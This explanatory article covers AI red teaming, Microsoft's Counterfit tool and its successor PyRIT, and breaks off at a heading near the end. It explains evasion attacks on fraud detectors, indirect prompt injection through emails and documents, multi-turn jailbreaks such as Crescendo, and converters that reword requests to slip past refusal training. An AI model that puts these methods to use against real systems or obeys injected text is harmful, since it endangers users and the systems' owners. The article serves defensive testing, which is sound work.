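# Testing AI systems by simulating attacks, and the role of Microsoft's Counterfit

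## What it means to test an AI system by simulating attacks

AI red teaming means testing an AI system by acting as an attacker, or as an ordinary user who happens to trigger a failure, under rules the system's owner has accepted. Testers record the failures so that somebody can fix them. They test chatbots, classifiers that screen payments or catch malware, and agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending email. Testers do much of this by hand and some of it with software such as Counterfit, a tool Microsoft released in 2021 that automatically runs published attacks against a model.

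The security firm HiddenLayer (2024) described one such exercise for a financial services company with over 50 million users and more than 5 billion transactions a year. The company's models classify transactions as fraudulent or legitimate. The testers started with transactions that the models had marked as fraudulent and tried to get them classified as legitimate by changing as few input fields as possible. They also looked for fields that an outsider could influence. HiddenLayer gave the client a ranked list of weaknesses. The account is a sales document that recommends HiddenLayer's own monitoring product and gives no figure for how often the testers succeeded.

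In 2020 Carminati, Santini and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, tested several fraud detectors on about a million real transfers from a banking group. Their simulated thief has taken over a victim's online banking and can see a month of past transactions. The thief can choose the amount, time and recipient of a transfer, but the detector also uses running totals and averages that depend on the victim's earlier activity. So the researchers trained a stand-in detector, generated candidate transfers, discarded those it flagged and submitted the rest to the real target. Depending on the detector, 60% to 100% of the fraudulent transfers got through. The frauds were synthetic and the experiment did not include the bank's human analysts, so the range does not measure the bank's losses.

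### Red teaming and its neighbours

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines red teaming as structured testing, often by adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system. The definition also covers undesirable behaviour that nobody foresaw and risks from misuse. This wide definition overlaps with several older kinds of test.

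Harguess and Ward (2025), in *Offensive Security for AI Systems*, arrange security tests by depth. A vulnerability assessment, or scan, lists the system's parts (datasets, models, software libraries, interfaces) and checks them against known weaknesses without attacking them. A scan might show that a model relies on an outdated library, but not whether an intruder could exploit it. In a penetration test, the testers try to exploit the weakness, usually in one component and in a copy of the system. In a full red team engagement, they pursue an objective, such as stealing a model or corrupting its outputs, by any route a real attacker might take within agreed legal and ethical limits. They often do so without warning the defenders, whose response is also being tested.

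On that scale, HiddenLayer's exercise looks more like a penetration test, because the company's account of it covers the fraud models and little of what surrounds them. People in AI rarely distinguish between the two terms, and the NIST definition covers both.

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a fixed way of scoring the answers, which makes it easy to compare many models. Microsoft's AI Red Team points out in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) that a benchmark can only measure harms that somebody has already defined. Red teaming takes far more human effort, but it can find new kinds of harm. Testers can also fit it to the setting where the system will work, which matters because the same language model poses more risk when it summarises patient records than when it helps with creative writing. A red team's findings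 can later go into a new benchmark.

Researchers disagree about how broad red teaming should be. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, complain that it has narrowed to finding flaws in individual models. They want red teams to question a project from its inception, including whether the problem needs AI at all. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) raises a more basic problem, which is that the field has no coherent theory. Red teamers generally aim for coverage, a view of everything that could go wrong with a system, but without a theory it is hard to say when they have looked in enough places.

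### Where the practice came from

The "red" in "red team" comes from Prussian war games. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the Prussian army adopted a tabletop game called Kriegsspiel in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. In the 1990s, such groups were often called tiger teams.

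Machine-learning researchers came to the subject separately. Vassilev and colleagues trace attacks on trained models to theoretical work from 1988 and to two papers from 2004 that showed altered messages could fool the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's group and Battista Biggio's group independently found an effective way to compute such alterations using the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. Szegedy's group applied the method to neural networks that classify images and coined the term "adversarial example" for an input changed on purpose, often slightly, to cause an error.

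Microsoft brought the two traditions together when it established its AI Red Team in 2018. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team at first looked for conventional security holes and ways to evade classical machine-learning models. Its work expanded with generative AI, and by October 2024 it had carried out over 80 operations covering more than 100 products. But *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites a systematic review which found that AI red teams and computer-security red teams mostly work apart, each with its own researchers and conferences. The paper argues for treating AI red teaming as a branch of computer-security red teaming.

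Security analysts also needed a common list of attacks. In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with contributions from 11 organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA and Bosch. Microsoft said the matrix followed the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks, so that analysts would not have to learn a new format. The matrix became MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacker tactics, techniques and case studies for AI systems. A tactic is a stage or aim within an attack, such as reconnaissance or data theft, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS also labels techniques by the strength of the evidence for them.

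Of the 16 tactics in version 2026.07, 14 have a cross-reference to a counterpart in ATT&CK, which means that much of an attack on an AI system is ordinary intrusion. The other two are gaining access to an AI model and preparing an attack on it, for instance by training a stand-in model.

### The threat model

Before testers simulate an attack, they write a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Without one, a result is hard to interpret, because a filter that stops an outsider may fail immediately against an employee who has its source code.

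The scheme that Bullwinkel and colleagues use at Microsoft has five parts. The system is the model or whole application under test, and the actor is the person the red team imitates. The third part covers the tactics and techniques, which the team matches to ATLAS and ATT&CK where it can, and the procedure, which is the exact steps that reproduce the attack. The weakness is whatever in the system makes the attack possible, and the impact is the resulting harm.

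Their example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. The actor is a scammer, who sends the user a message with a hidden instruction that makes the assistant show a malicious link. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish the application designer's instructions from text that arrives as data. The impact depends on what the link does, and might be stolen data or malware on the user's computer.

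Testers need not simulate a hostile user. In one Microsoft operation, they played users in distress and observed how a chatbot responded. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss to see which gender it gave each. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for an innocent user to stumble on harmful output than for a determined attacker to extract the same output, and they observe that most safety research assumes an attacker.

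This scheme covers what the attacker knows under its tactics, not under a separate heading. Each of the model-level case studies lists access to the model as the first step. Carminati and colleagues describe a thief's knowledge more explicitly, using five items: the detector's training data, the features it computes, its learning algorithm, its parameters and the victim's past transactions. For each item, they state whether the thief has all, part or none of it.

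### What the attacker can see

Testers usually reduce these details to two levels of access. With open-box access, the tester can see the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. With closed-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. The older terms are "white-box" and "black-box".

Vassilev and colleagues define the terms a little differently. Their white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's architecture, and may also know the defences. Their gray-box category covers everything between white-box and black-box, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters. Few real attackers have full knowledge, but testers assume it to learn how the system performs in the worst case.

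Closed-box access also varies. Some systems return a score or confidence level with each answer, while others return only the verdict, which gives an attacker less information. An attacker may also develop the attack without querying the target, by training a substitute model, attacking that with open-box methods and then trying the resulting inputs on the real system. This often works because different models that learn the same task tend to make similar mistakes. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) tests this by altering fraudulent card transactions until a simple linear model classifies them as legitimate, then giving the altered records to a random forest, a quite different kind of model that combines many decision trees.

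In banking experiments by Carminati and colleagues, thieves succeeded significantly more often only when they had full knowledge of the detector. Thieves with partial knowledge did about as well as those who knew almost nothing. This should worry anyone who relies on keeping a model's design secret, although the finding comes from one bank's data.

### The families of attack

Most attacks that testers try fall into seven families, which differ in the attacker's goal and the access the attacker needs.

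| Attack | What the attacker wants | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A wrong output from a trained model | Control of the input, plus the model's parameters, queries to it or a substitute |
| Model extraction | A copy of the model's behaviour, or details of its design | Queries |
| Model inversion | Features of the training data | Queries or the parameters |
| Membership inference | To learn whether a given record was in the training data | Usually queries alone |
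| Poisoning | A model that later misbehaves | Control of some training data, or of the model itself |
| Prompt injection | A language model that follows the attacker's hidden instructions | Control of something the model will read |
| Jailbreak | Output that the model's training taught it to refuse | An ordinary user's access |

These definitions mostly agree with those of Vassilev and colleagues, but some differences matter when reading test reports. They describe extraction as learning a model's architecture and parameters. They add that research has shown an exact copy to be impossible, so an attacker has to settle for a model that does the same job about as well. Extraction is often a step towards another attack, since the thief can study the copy with open-box methods and plan an evasion.

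Model inversion against a classifier produces a representative of a class that resembles the training examples, but it does not directly return any individual record. Membership inference determines only whether a given record was in the training data, which can still be damaging if the data came from patients with a rare disease. One widely used method relies on the fact that training reduces a model's error on the records it sees, so an unusually small error on a record suggests that it was in the training data.

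A poisoning attack begins before the model goes into service. The attacker might degrade the model for everyone, change its answer on a few chosen cases, or plant a backdoor, which is a pattern that triggers a chosen error whenever it appears in an input. A backdoor usually requires access to both the training data and the later inputs.

People differ most in how they use the term "prompt injection". Vassilev and colleagues use it for any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted text to a prompt from someone with more authority, such as the application's designer. The attacker may be the user, who types the text, or a third party, who places instructions in a web page, document or email that the model reads. Vassilev and colleagues call the second case indirect prompt injection, and this is what many people mean by "prompt injection" alone. The third party may never use the system, and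 the victim is often its user. Vassilev and colleagues class a jailbreak, in which the user tries to get round the restrictions on the model's output, as a direct prompting attack. A single figure for "prompt injection" in a test report may therefore combine two different threats.

### Evasion as a search for the smallest change

Evasion is the type of attack with the clearest mathematical definition. The attacker looks for the smallest change to an input that alters the model's output. If x is the input, f the model and d the change, the attacker wants the smallest d for which f(x + d) differs from f(x).

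A linear classifier shows how this works. Suppose a fraud filter multiplies one numerical field by 3 and another by 4, adds a constant, and flags the transaction if the total is above zero. One transaction scores 5. Its distance from the boundary, where the score is zero, is the score divided by the length of the weight vector (3, 4), or 5/√(3² + 4²) = 1. The shortest way to reach the boundary is to lower the first field by 0.6 and the second by 0.8. This reduces the score by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, to zero, so the filter no longer flags the transaction.

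For the same model and transaction, the "smallest" change depends on what the attacker wants to limit and which fields the attacker can change. The figure of 1 measures the change as a straight-line distance. HiddenLayer's testers wanted to alter the fewest fields, and here lowering the second field alone by just over 1.25 is enough. An attacker who wants no single field to move far would lower both by a little over 5/7, or about 0.71. If the attacker can't change the second field, the first has to fall by more than 5/3, or about 1.67.

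The boundary of a neural network is curved, so one division does not give the answer. DeepFool, a well-known open-box method, treats the boundary as if it were straight near the current input, computes the step as above, takes it and repeats. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) includes DeepFool among the attacks in a test of credit-scoring models. With closed-box access, the attacker cannot see the 3 and the 4, but can work them out by making small changes to one field at a time if the filter returns scores. If it returns only verdicts, the attacker must find the boundary by trial and error, which takes more queries.

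Real records also have to make sense. A photograph is still valid after slight changes to its pixels, but a bank can reject a loan record whose instalments do not match its amount before any model sees it. Attackers also cannot edit every field. They may control what they declare about themselves but not their credit-bureau history. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of these constraints on a public set of loan data. When an attack ran without them and invalid records were discarded afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful records remained. When the attack followed the data's rules from the start and changed only the fields an attacker could control, it produced 2,832.3, with the same limit on the size of the change. Testing with only the first procedure would have made the model look nearly safe.

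Looking for the smallest change that gets a transaction past a filter is the wrong test for some frauds. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) observes that a card thief has no original transaction to disguise and can choose the values freely. The thief only needs a profitable purchase that the filter will accept, however different it is from earlier purchases.

### From permission to retest

At the start of an exercise, the owner and the testers agree on which parts of the system the testers may attack and what they must not do, such as corrupting a model in service or exposing customers' data. Harguess and Ward note that penetration testers usually work on a replica or in a staging environment to avoid such harm. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, since a replica may lack the live system's monitoring.

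The next step is to define the threat model. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting with the harm that could occur in the real world and working back to the ways an attacker could cause it. Starting from a favourite technique is more likely to produce an unimportant finding. They also consider what the model can do. For example, testers don't need to try encoded instructions on a small model that cannot read an unusual text encoding.

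Harguess and Ward divide the attack into several steps. The team studies the target, including whatever its makers have published about it, and then obtains the model or builds a substitute on which to develop the attack. Failures at this stage carry no penalty and alert no one. Finally, the team launches the attack against the target.

A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, then decides whether the attack worked. A rule is enough for a fraud filter, provided it also checks that the altered record is valid. Text is harder to judge. Microsoft's team finds that a language model is good at simple judgments, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where the team has turned to human experts. Generative models can also respond differently each time to the same input, so testers repeat their attempts. In the test with the secretary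 and the boss, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the images by hand. The attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as met.

The testers write a report on what they did, what happened and what they recommend, usually with a severity rating for each finding. After a full engagement, the report also covers when the defenders could have noticed the attack but did not. Someone else normally fixes the problems. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to deal with them.

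Organisations need to test a system again after fixing its flaws. Majumdar and colleagues want them to track each finding, rank it by risk, fix it and verify that the fix has not created a new problem. They call red teaming without these steps a performance. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair. Retesting should include new attacks as well as the old ones, because a defence can block the exact inputs that testers reported and still fail against a slight variation. Researchers have broken many published defences against evasion in this way, so Vassilev and colleagues call for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence.

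## How Counterfit works

Counterfit runs attacks that researchers had already written and gathered in software libraries. Each library has its own conventions, but Counterfit provides one set of commands for several of them, so a tester can try many attacks without learning each library separately. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Releases Open Source 'Counterfit' Tool for Attacking AI Systems* (2021) reported Counterfit's open-source release on 3 May 2021.

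Counterfit is spelled without the second "e" of "counterfeit". Some journalists include it, as in ITPro's *Microsoft launches open source tool Counterfeit to prevent AI hacking*, so searching for both spellings may turn up more of the early coverage.

### One tool in place of many scripts

Microsoft built Counterfit for its own red team, which had started with scripts that each attacked one particular model. A script like this mixes the attack with details of the model, such as its input format and how to reach it, so testing a second model means rewriting much of the script. Counterfit separates the attack from these details, so the tester can describe a model once and then run any suitable attack against it.

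By the time of the release, the red team routinely used Counterfit against Microsoft's live AI services, and the company was trying it on models still in development. Microsoft had also asked outside organisations, from small businesses to government bodies, to test their own models with it. The company expected wider demand because most of the 28 organisations it had surveyed said they lacked the right tools.

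Counterfit was intended for security professionals, so it borrows its workflow and vocabulary from tools they already knew, such as Metasploit, which penetration testers use to attack ordinary computer systems. In both, the tester picks a target, picks a known attack, adjusts its options and runs it. *Using Microsoft Counterfit to create adversarial examples for Husky AI*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes a trial of the first release on a home-made classifier that recognises photographs of huskies. It reports that the opening screen resembled Metasploit's and that a quick, easy attack made the classifier label a plush rabbit as a husky.

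Users still need to understand machine learning, even though the commands are familiar. The blogger had to write code to connect the model, had trouble with the dimensions of the images, and found that some attacks crashed. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) argue that Counterfit requires a deep knowledge of attack types and settings, which makes it too difficult for people who only need a routine check. Dheekonda helped create Counterfit, so the criticism is well informed, but all three now work for Dreadnode, and their paper presents a Dreadnode agent that would do the same work from instructions in plain English.

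### Targets and frameworks

In Counterfit, a target is a short piece of code that wraps the model under test. The tester writes one method that loads the model and another that sends it an input and returns its output. The target also specifies the type of data the model accepts, the shape of an input and the possible outputs, and includes sample inputs to attack. The model can be a file on the tester's computer or a service at a web address.

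The target also determines how to turn the model's scores into an answer. By default, Counterfit takes the answer with the highest score, as shown in Microsoft's *Public internal CF updates to public*, the set of code changes that produced version 1.1.0. Testers can, and sometimes must, replace this rule. Suppose a bank blocks any transaction with a fraud score of 30% or more, and an attack lowers one transaction's score from 80% to 40%. The score for "legitimate" is now 60%, so under the default rule Counterfit counts the attack as a success, although the bank would still block the transaction.

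Test results can also depend on how much of the real system the target includes. In the husky experiment, the author sent images directly to the model file and planned to attack the website in front of the model later. *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, a late 2021 talk by Pearce and Severi, warns that saving an altered image as a JPG can ruin the attack because compression changes the pixels again. If a real service compresses uploaded images, a test on the model alone may reveal a weakness that an outsider cannot exploit in the same way.

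A framework, in Counterfit's vocabulary, is the code that connects it to an attack library. There are three:

- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, usually called ART, supplies attacks on models that read images or tables.
- TextAttack supplies attacks on models that read text.
- AugLy, a library from Facebook, alters images in everyday ways, such as blurring, cropping, adding an emoji or making the picture look like a screenshot.

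Microsoft calls the AugLy changes "common corruptions" and accepts that they are not strictly adversarial. They still belong in a red team's work, since an ordinary user can accidentally cause a failure by cropping a photograph.

The README, or introductory page, in Microsoft's *Counterfit* repository lists 69 different attacks: 19 from ART, 19 from TextAttack and 31 from AugLy. Only some of them apply to any one model. For example, only 13 can be used on a fraud filter that takes tables as input, and nine of those are evasion attacks.

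### How Counterfit matches attacks to targets

When a tester chooses an attack, Counterfit looks for it in the frameworks and checks that it works on the target's type of data. HopSkipJump, an evasion attack from ART, works on images and tables, so it can run against the sample model that classifies handwritten digits but not the one that classifies film reviews. If the types match, the framework builds the attack and Counterfit runs it.

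This check prevents some mistakes but is coarse. One of the 13 attacks for tables shifts and rotates its input, which makes sense for a photograph but not for a record of a bank transfer.

The check also does not compare an attack's label, open-box or closed-box, with the access the target allows. Some labels in version 1.1.0 are wrong or confusing. The SimBA attack is labeled open-box but described as closed-box, and three attacks that copy a model are labeled "inversion" instead of "extraction". A tester who selected attacks by label to fit a threat model could leave out a relevant one.

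An open-box attack normally needs the model's gradient. If a closed-box target returns probabilities, Counterfit can estimate the gradient by sending the target extra queries, so testers can try some open-box methods without the model's parameters.

### The credit-fraud example

The README shows a complete test in a few lines of code. The target is a sample model that comes with Counterfit and classifies card transactions. Each transaction is a row of 30 numbers, and the tester has only closed-box access.

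The tester first loads the target, including its model and sample transactions, and then chooses the HopSkipJump attack. HopSkipJump needs only the model's final decision, not a score, so it suits an attacker who can see only whether a payment went through. Counterfit confirms that HopSkipJump works on tabular data and prepares the attack.

When the tester starts the run, Counterfit takes the first transaction from the samples, unless the tester chooses another, and has the model classify it. HopSkipJump then looks for a row of numbers that gets a different answer and tries to bring that row as close as possible to the original transaction. This takes many queries because each answer reveals only which side of the boundary a row is on. At the end, Counterfit has the model classify the altered row and compares the answer with the first one.

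The README does not show a result, but the expected result in Microsoft's automated check of the same example is "1/1", which apparently means one success on one transaction. The check confirms that the software works, but a result from a demonstration model is weak evidence of how a bank's fraud filter would perform.

Successes also need careful interpretation because, by default, Counterfit counts any change in the model's answer. If the first sample is a legitimate purchase, an attack that makes it look fraudulent counts as a success, even though it wouldn't help a thief. Counterfit also takes the original answer from the model rather than from a trusted record of which transactions were fraudulent, so if the model had missed a fraud, an attack that made it flag the transaction would count too. To test whether thieves could evade detection, the tester has to choose known frauds that the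 model catches and attack those.

The altered row may not be a possible transaction either. Version 1.1.0 gives an ART evasion attack the original row but no information about which fields an outsider controls or how the fields depend on each other. The loan-data experiment by Zeng and colleagues showed how much such rules can change a result. Matilda Rhode, a cybersecurity researcher at Airbus whom Microsoft quoted at the launch, stressed the need to learn which attacks on a model's numerical inputs are feasible in the real world. A tester could write the bank's rules into the target so that it rejects impossible rows, but Counterfit does not provide those rules.

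### What an engineer can learn from the log

By default, Counterfit logs only the number of queries sent to the target. If the tester selects a fuller log before the run, Counterfit saves an entry for every query. Separately, it can save a summary of each run with the model's answers before and after the attack and the time taken.

Comparing the query count with the bank's limits helps show whether an attack is practical. If the bank blocks a card after five refused payments, an attack that needs 20,000 queries is impractical from a single card, while one that needs three is a more urgent problem. Counterfit cannot make this comparison because it has no information about the bank's limits.

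Counterfit's on-screen messages can mislead. In a demonstration that Microsoft published with version 1.1.0, Counterfit runs the HopSkipJump attack on a model that classifies satellite images. The attack fails at its first step because it cannot find a random image that the model misclassifies. Counterfit prints a message saying so, then prints "success: Attack completed", which means only that the program finished. The tester has to look up the finding about the model separately.

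If an attack stops with an error, Counterfit prints a failure message and ends the run before checking the model's final answer. An engineer who records that run as a failed attack would be mistaking a software fault for evidence that the model is robust.

When a tester runs several attacks as a scan, Counterfit prints a table with the number and percentage of successes for each attack. The percentage is the share of all attempts that succeeded, including repeated attempts on the same record. A result of 90% could therefore mean nine successes in ten attempts on a single transaction, which shows one weak spot, or nine successes across ten different transactions, which suggests a widespread problem.

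The table also lists a "best" result for each attack. Counterfit picks the one where the model was most confident in its wrong answer, and breaks ties by choosing the one with fewer queries. It ignores the size of the change, so an image could rank first even if the alteration were obvious. The husky experiment produced such an image, and its author noted how strongly the attack had distorted the rabbit.

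To investigate why the model failed, an engineer can compare the original and altered inputs in these records and look for a pattern, such as a fraud filter relying too heavily on one field. The records do not include the cause or a repair, and they do not show whether the bank's other controls would have stopped the payment.

### From the first release to version 1.0

Counterfit changed considerably in its first year. In December 2021 Microsoft announced a much larger set of attacks for the tool, and the notes for version 1.0 describe most of the same additions.

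| | May 2021 | December 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Evasion | Evasion, model extraction, model inversion, inference about the training data, common corruptions |
| Libraries | ART, TextAttack | ART, TextAttack, AugLy |
| Access needed by the ART attacks | Closed-box | Closed-box or open-box |
| Inputs | Tables, images, text | Tables, images, text, HTML, Windows executable files |

At launch, Microsoft promised attacks to "evade and steal AI models", but according to the version 1.0 notes, the first release took only closed-box evasion attacks from ART. The December update added model-stealing attacks, including Knockoff Nets, which trains a copy on the target's outputs. Pearce, who led the red team in Microsoft's Azure machine-learning security group, and Severi call model stealing, or extraction, the most fundamental kind of attack.

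The expansion came from a change in design. The first release wrapped each attack individually, while version 1.0 of Counterfit left most of the work to the attack libraries and so could offer many more of their attacks. According to the notes, the first release had also been hard to use for anything beyond the basics unless the user knew the code.

The December announcement does not reliably describe what the tool can do now. The README's current lists don't include HTML pages or Windows programs, which are the inputs of phishing and malware detectors, two of the models a security team would most want to test. The reporting code in version 1.1.0 handles only text, images and tables. That version also added two sample targets from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to balance a pole on a moving cart, and let programmers call Counterfit from their own Python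 code.

### Three ways to use it

Microsoft proposed three uses for Counterfit. The first is in red team operations, where a tester wants a working attack quickly. Microsoft's team used it to automate techniques from the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the forerunner of ATLAS, and replay them against live services. Testers can also run Counterfit from scripts, connect it to other attack tools and control the network traffic it sends to the target. Controlling traffic matters when the exercise includes defenders, because thousands of similar queries in a few minutes might alert them to the attack.

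Microsoft calls the second use vulnerability scanning. Unlike the scans that Harguess and Ward describe, a Counterfit scan carries out real attacks. An organisation can run a set of attacks against a model to establish a baseline, then repeat them after each repair or retraining to see whether fewer succeed.

Two scans are comparable only if they use the same records, the same settings and the same rule for turning scores into answers. Even then the results can differ by chance, because HopSkipJump starts from random inputs. A single attempt before a repair and another after it are poor evidence that the repair worked.

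A tester can keep an attack's default settings, choose values at random, or let Counterfit search for values that lead to small changes and few queries. Pearce and Severi describe the settings of an evasion attack as "make-or-break", so if a scan with the default settings finds nothing, the reason may be the settings rather than the model's robustness.

The third use is logging attacks. Microsoft hoped these records would help data scientists and engineers understand how their models fail. The default log does not keep individual queries, so a team that wants to study them has to turn on the fuller log in advance or run the attack again.

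### Arsenal and the simulated intruder

Counterfit starts from a model that the tester can already reach, but a real attacker may first have to break into a company's network and find the model. In March 2023 Microsoft and MITRE released Arsenal, a plug-in that connects Counterfit to CALDERA, MITRE's software for simulating intruders. CALDERA automatically carries out the actions in an adversary profile, which sets out what a particular kind of attacker would do.

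With Arsenal, those actions can include attacks from Counterfit's library. A security team can then simulate an intrusion in which attacking a model is one of several steps. The plug-in uses the tactics and techniques in ATLAS, so the team can describe the results in the same terms as other exercises. MITRE (2023) says that security staff can use the plug-in without a deep background in machine learning.

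Charles Clancy, a senior vice president at MITRE, argued that most automated tools of the time were better suited to researching specific weaknesses in a model than to studying threats to a model inside a company's network. This is a fair description of Counterfit on its own. It is harder to judge whether the Arsenal plug-in closed the gap, because MITRE reports no exercise in its announcement in which Arsenal found a weakness that Counterfit alone had missed. MITRE also acknowledges that Arsenal had only a limited number of adversary profiles, though it and Microsoft planned to add more as researchers documented new attacks.

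### Does Counterfit test for poisoning?

Published accounts disagree about whether Counterfit covers poisoning. Dheekonda and colleagues say it has "comprehensive coverage of model evasion and poisoning attacks" on audio, tables, images and text. Their claim deserves a careful check because they worked on Counterfit and on Microsoft's red team.

The README for the public version of Counterfit lists no poisoning attacks and no attacks on audio. The code for version 1.1.0 names six of ART's poisoning attacks, but only on a list of attacks still in progress, and the program that prepares attacks for use skips everything on that list. The list also includes an attack on speech recognition, with a note that Counterfit had no speech models to test it on. The code contains a few lines that would run a poisoning attack if one were available.

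The mismatch may have an innocent explanation. The code that version 1.1.0 replaced included set-up steps for two poisoning attacks, so an earlier version may have been able to load them. According to the version 1.0 notes, Microsoft's internal copy might have attacks of its own, and the 2026 paper may describe that copy. The person who ran the husky experiment noticed in 2021 that methods for planting a backdoor were missing and assumed they would be added later. The version of Counterfit available for download today has no ready-made poisoning test.

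Poisoning tests would fit awkwardly into Counterfit's design, because they need to interfere with training, and a Counterfit target normally represents a finished model that takes inputs and returns answers. In a typical poisoning test, the tester adds corrupted records to a copy of the training data, trains a new model on it and compares the new model's behaviour with the old one's. A fraud filter could withstand all 13 of Counterfit's attacks for tabular data while an employee was secretly changing the labels on next month's training data.

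### What lies outside the model

When Microsoft announced an expanded version of Counterfit in December 2021, it warned that relying too much on academic attacks against models "oversimplifies the problem in practice". At the same time, it released a framework for assessing the risks of an entire AI system, covering data collection, the supply chain, deployment and recovery plans.

Counterfit can show that a model misclassifies an altered input. It does not inspect the software packages that the model depends on, check who can replace the model file, or find a database of customer records left open to the internet. It can attack a model that a company downloaded from a public website, but it cannot establish who made the model or what went into its training. A red team can examine these other risks with other tools and use Counterfit to attack the model.

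Counterfit expects a fixed list of possible answers and counts an attack as successful when the answer changes. This suits the README's only sample text target, which classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Language models such as chatbots are harder to test this way because they can give countless acceptable replies. A different reply is not necessarily a failure, so somebody has to decide whether it is harmful.

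An agent complicates testing further, because the harm may lie in an email it sends rather than in the text it displays. Counterfit's listed attacks do not include jailbreaks or prompt injection. A programmer could write a target that sorts a chatbot's replies into "harmful" and "harmless", but researchers designed the TextAttack attacks mainly for conventional language-processing models. Microsoft's AI Red Team later built a separate tool, PyRIT, for generative AI.

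### The state of the project

Counterfit is still available, but development appears to have stopped. In March 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data about open-source projects, listed 24 open issues and dated the last change to the repository to 4 October 2023. A copy of the README from April 2026 still gave the version as 1.1.0 and listed Windows and macOS support as coming soon. For now, Windows users have to run Counterfit through a Linux layer.

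The README does not mention that Microsoft has retired the project, so a visitor could easily mistake Counterfit for a current tool. Many online lists of AI security software still recommend it, and at least one includes it under large language model security.

Counterfit's installation instructions set up Python 3.8, which stopped receiving security fixes in October 2024. Later versions meet the README's requirements, but the automated tests in Counterfit 1.1.0 used only 3.8. A team using Counterfit now should expect to maintain an old software environment, preferably isolated from its other systems, and to fix any faults itself. Because ART and TextAttack are separate projects, the team can instead call either one directly and write its own code for the targets and reports.

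## Tools for testing language models and agents

Microsoft's red team began testing generative AI in 2022 with one-off scripts, as it had tested classifiers before it built Counterfit. Instead of extending Counterfit to the new systems, Microsoft released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, in 2024. It explained that Counterfit was still useful for traditional machine learning but did not meet the team's needs for generative AI (Microsoft, 2024).

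### Why a classifier tool does not carry over

Suppose a tester tries to get a bank's chatbot to reveal another customer's balance. The reply might be a refusal, the real balance, an invented balance, or a refusal followed by a strong hint. Counterfit's check for a changed answer cannot distinguish between these replies. A judge has to read the reply, so the test result depends on both the judge and the chatbot.

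HopSkipJump may send a fraud filter thousands of queries, but the filter treats each one separately. A chatbot's replies depend on the earlier conversation, and some attacks exploit this. In Crescendo, a published attack, the attacker opens with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden request over several turns. A tool that runs Crescendo must keep track of the conversation and write each message based on the last reply.

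When testing an agent, the tester also has to control what the agent reads, because a document may contain a prompt injection. The tester must also observe what the agent does, because the harm may come from an action rather than the reply.

Microsoft gave two further reasons for starting again. Replies vary from run to run because of the model, the software around it and any plug-ins. The red team also had to look for unfair or inaccurate content along with security failures. Checking every kind of harm by hand, in text, images and sound, with several attempts at each, would take too long.

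### The parts of an automated test

Most of the later tools combine the same seven parts, under various names: an objective, a set of prompts, converters, an attack strategy, a target, a judge and a record. In a test of the bank's chatbot, for example, the objective is to make it reveal another customer's balance, so the testers add a fictitious customer with an unusual balance to a copy of the database. They then write some opening requests or take them from a published collection.

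Converters change the form of a request but not its purpose, for instance by translating it, rewording it or putting it into an image. They are useful because, as Dheekonda and colleagues point out, developers train most models to refuse harmful requests mainly in ordinary English text. Some converters follow a fixed rule, which makes them fast and repeatable. Others use a language model, which produces more natural wording that can vary from run to run.

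The attack strategy determines what to send and when. A single-turn strategy sends one message and scores the reply. In a multi-turn strategy, an attacker model receives the score and writes the next message, and this repeats until the judge marks the objective as met or the attack reaches its limit.

For this objective, the judge can be a simple rule that checks each reply for the fictitious customer's balance. To test whether the chatbot gives dangerous financial advice, the testers would need a person or another language model as the judge. The tool records every message and score, so an engineer can study a failure and a person can overrule the judge.

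A multi-turn test may involve three language models, one attacking, one under test and one judging. A failed attack may mean that the target is robust, that the attacker was weak, or that the judge was too strict.

### PyRIT

PyRIT's parts are interchangeable, so testers can use a prompt written for one attack in another, chain several converters or replace the judge. Microsoft defines a target as whatever receives the prompt. For example, to test for prompt injection, PyRIT can place a document with hidden instructions in online storage, then query an assistant that reads from it, and both the storage and the assistant count as targets.

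PyRIT's first release handled text, and later versions added images, audio and video. PyRIT can also test a complete application, including its filters, through the application's web connection or by operating a browser.

The current version of PyRIT in early December 2026 is 1.2.1. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page describes three ways to use it: a command-line scanner, a graphical interface for exploring a system by hand, and a Python framework for building new tests. Version 1.0 came out only on 24 July 2026, according to *PyRIT Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake. That version removed older interfaces and changed how PyRIT stores results, so teams have to convert earlier scripts.

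### PyRIT inside Microsoft's products

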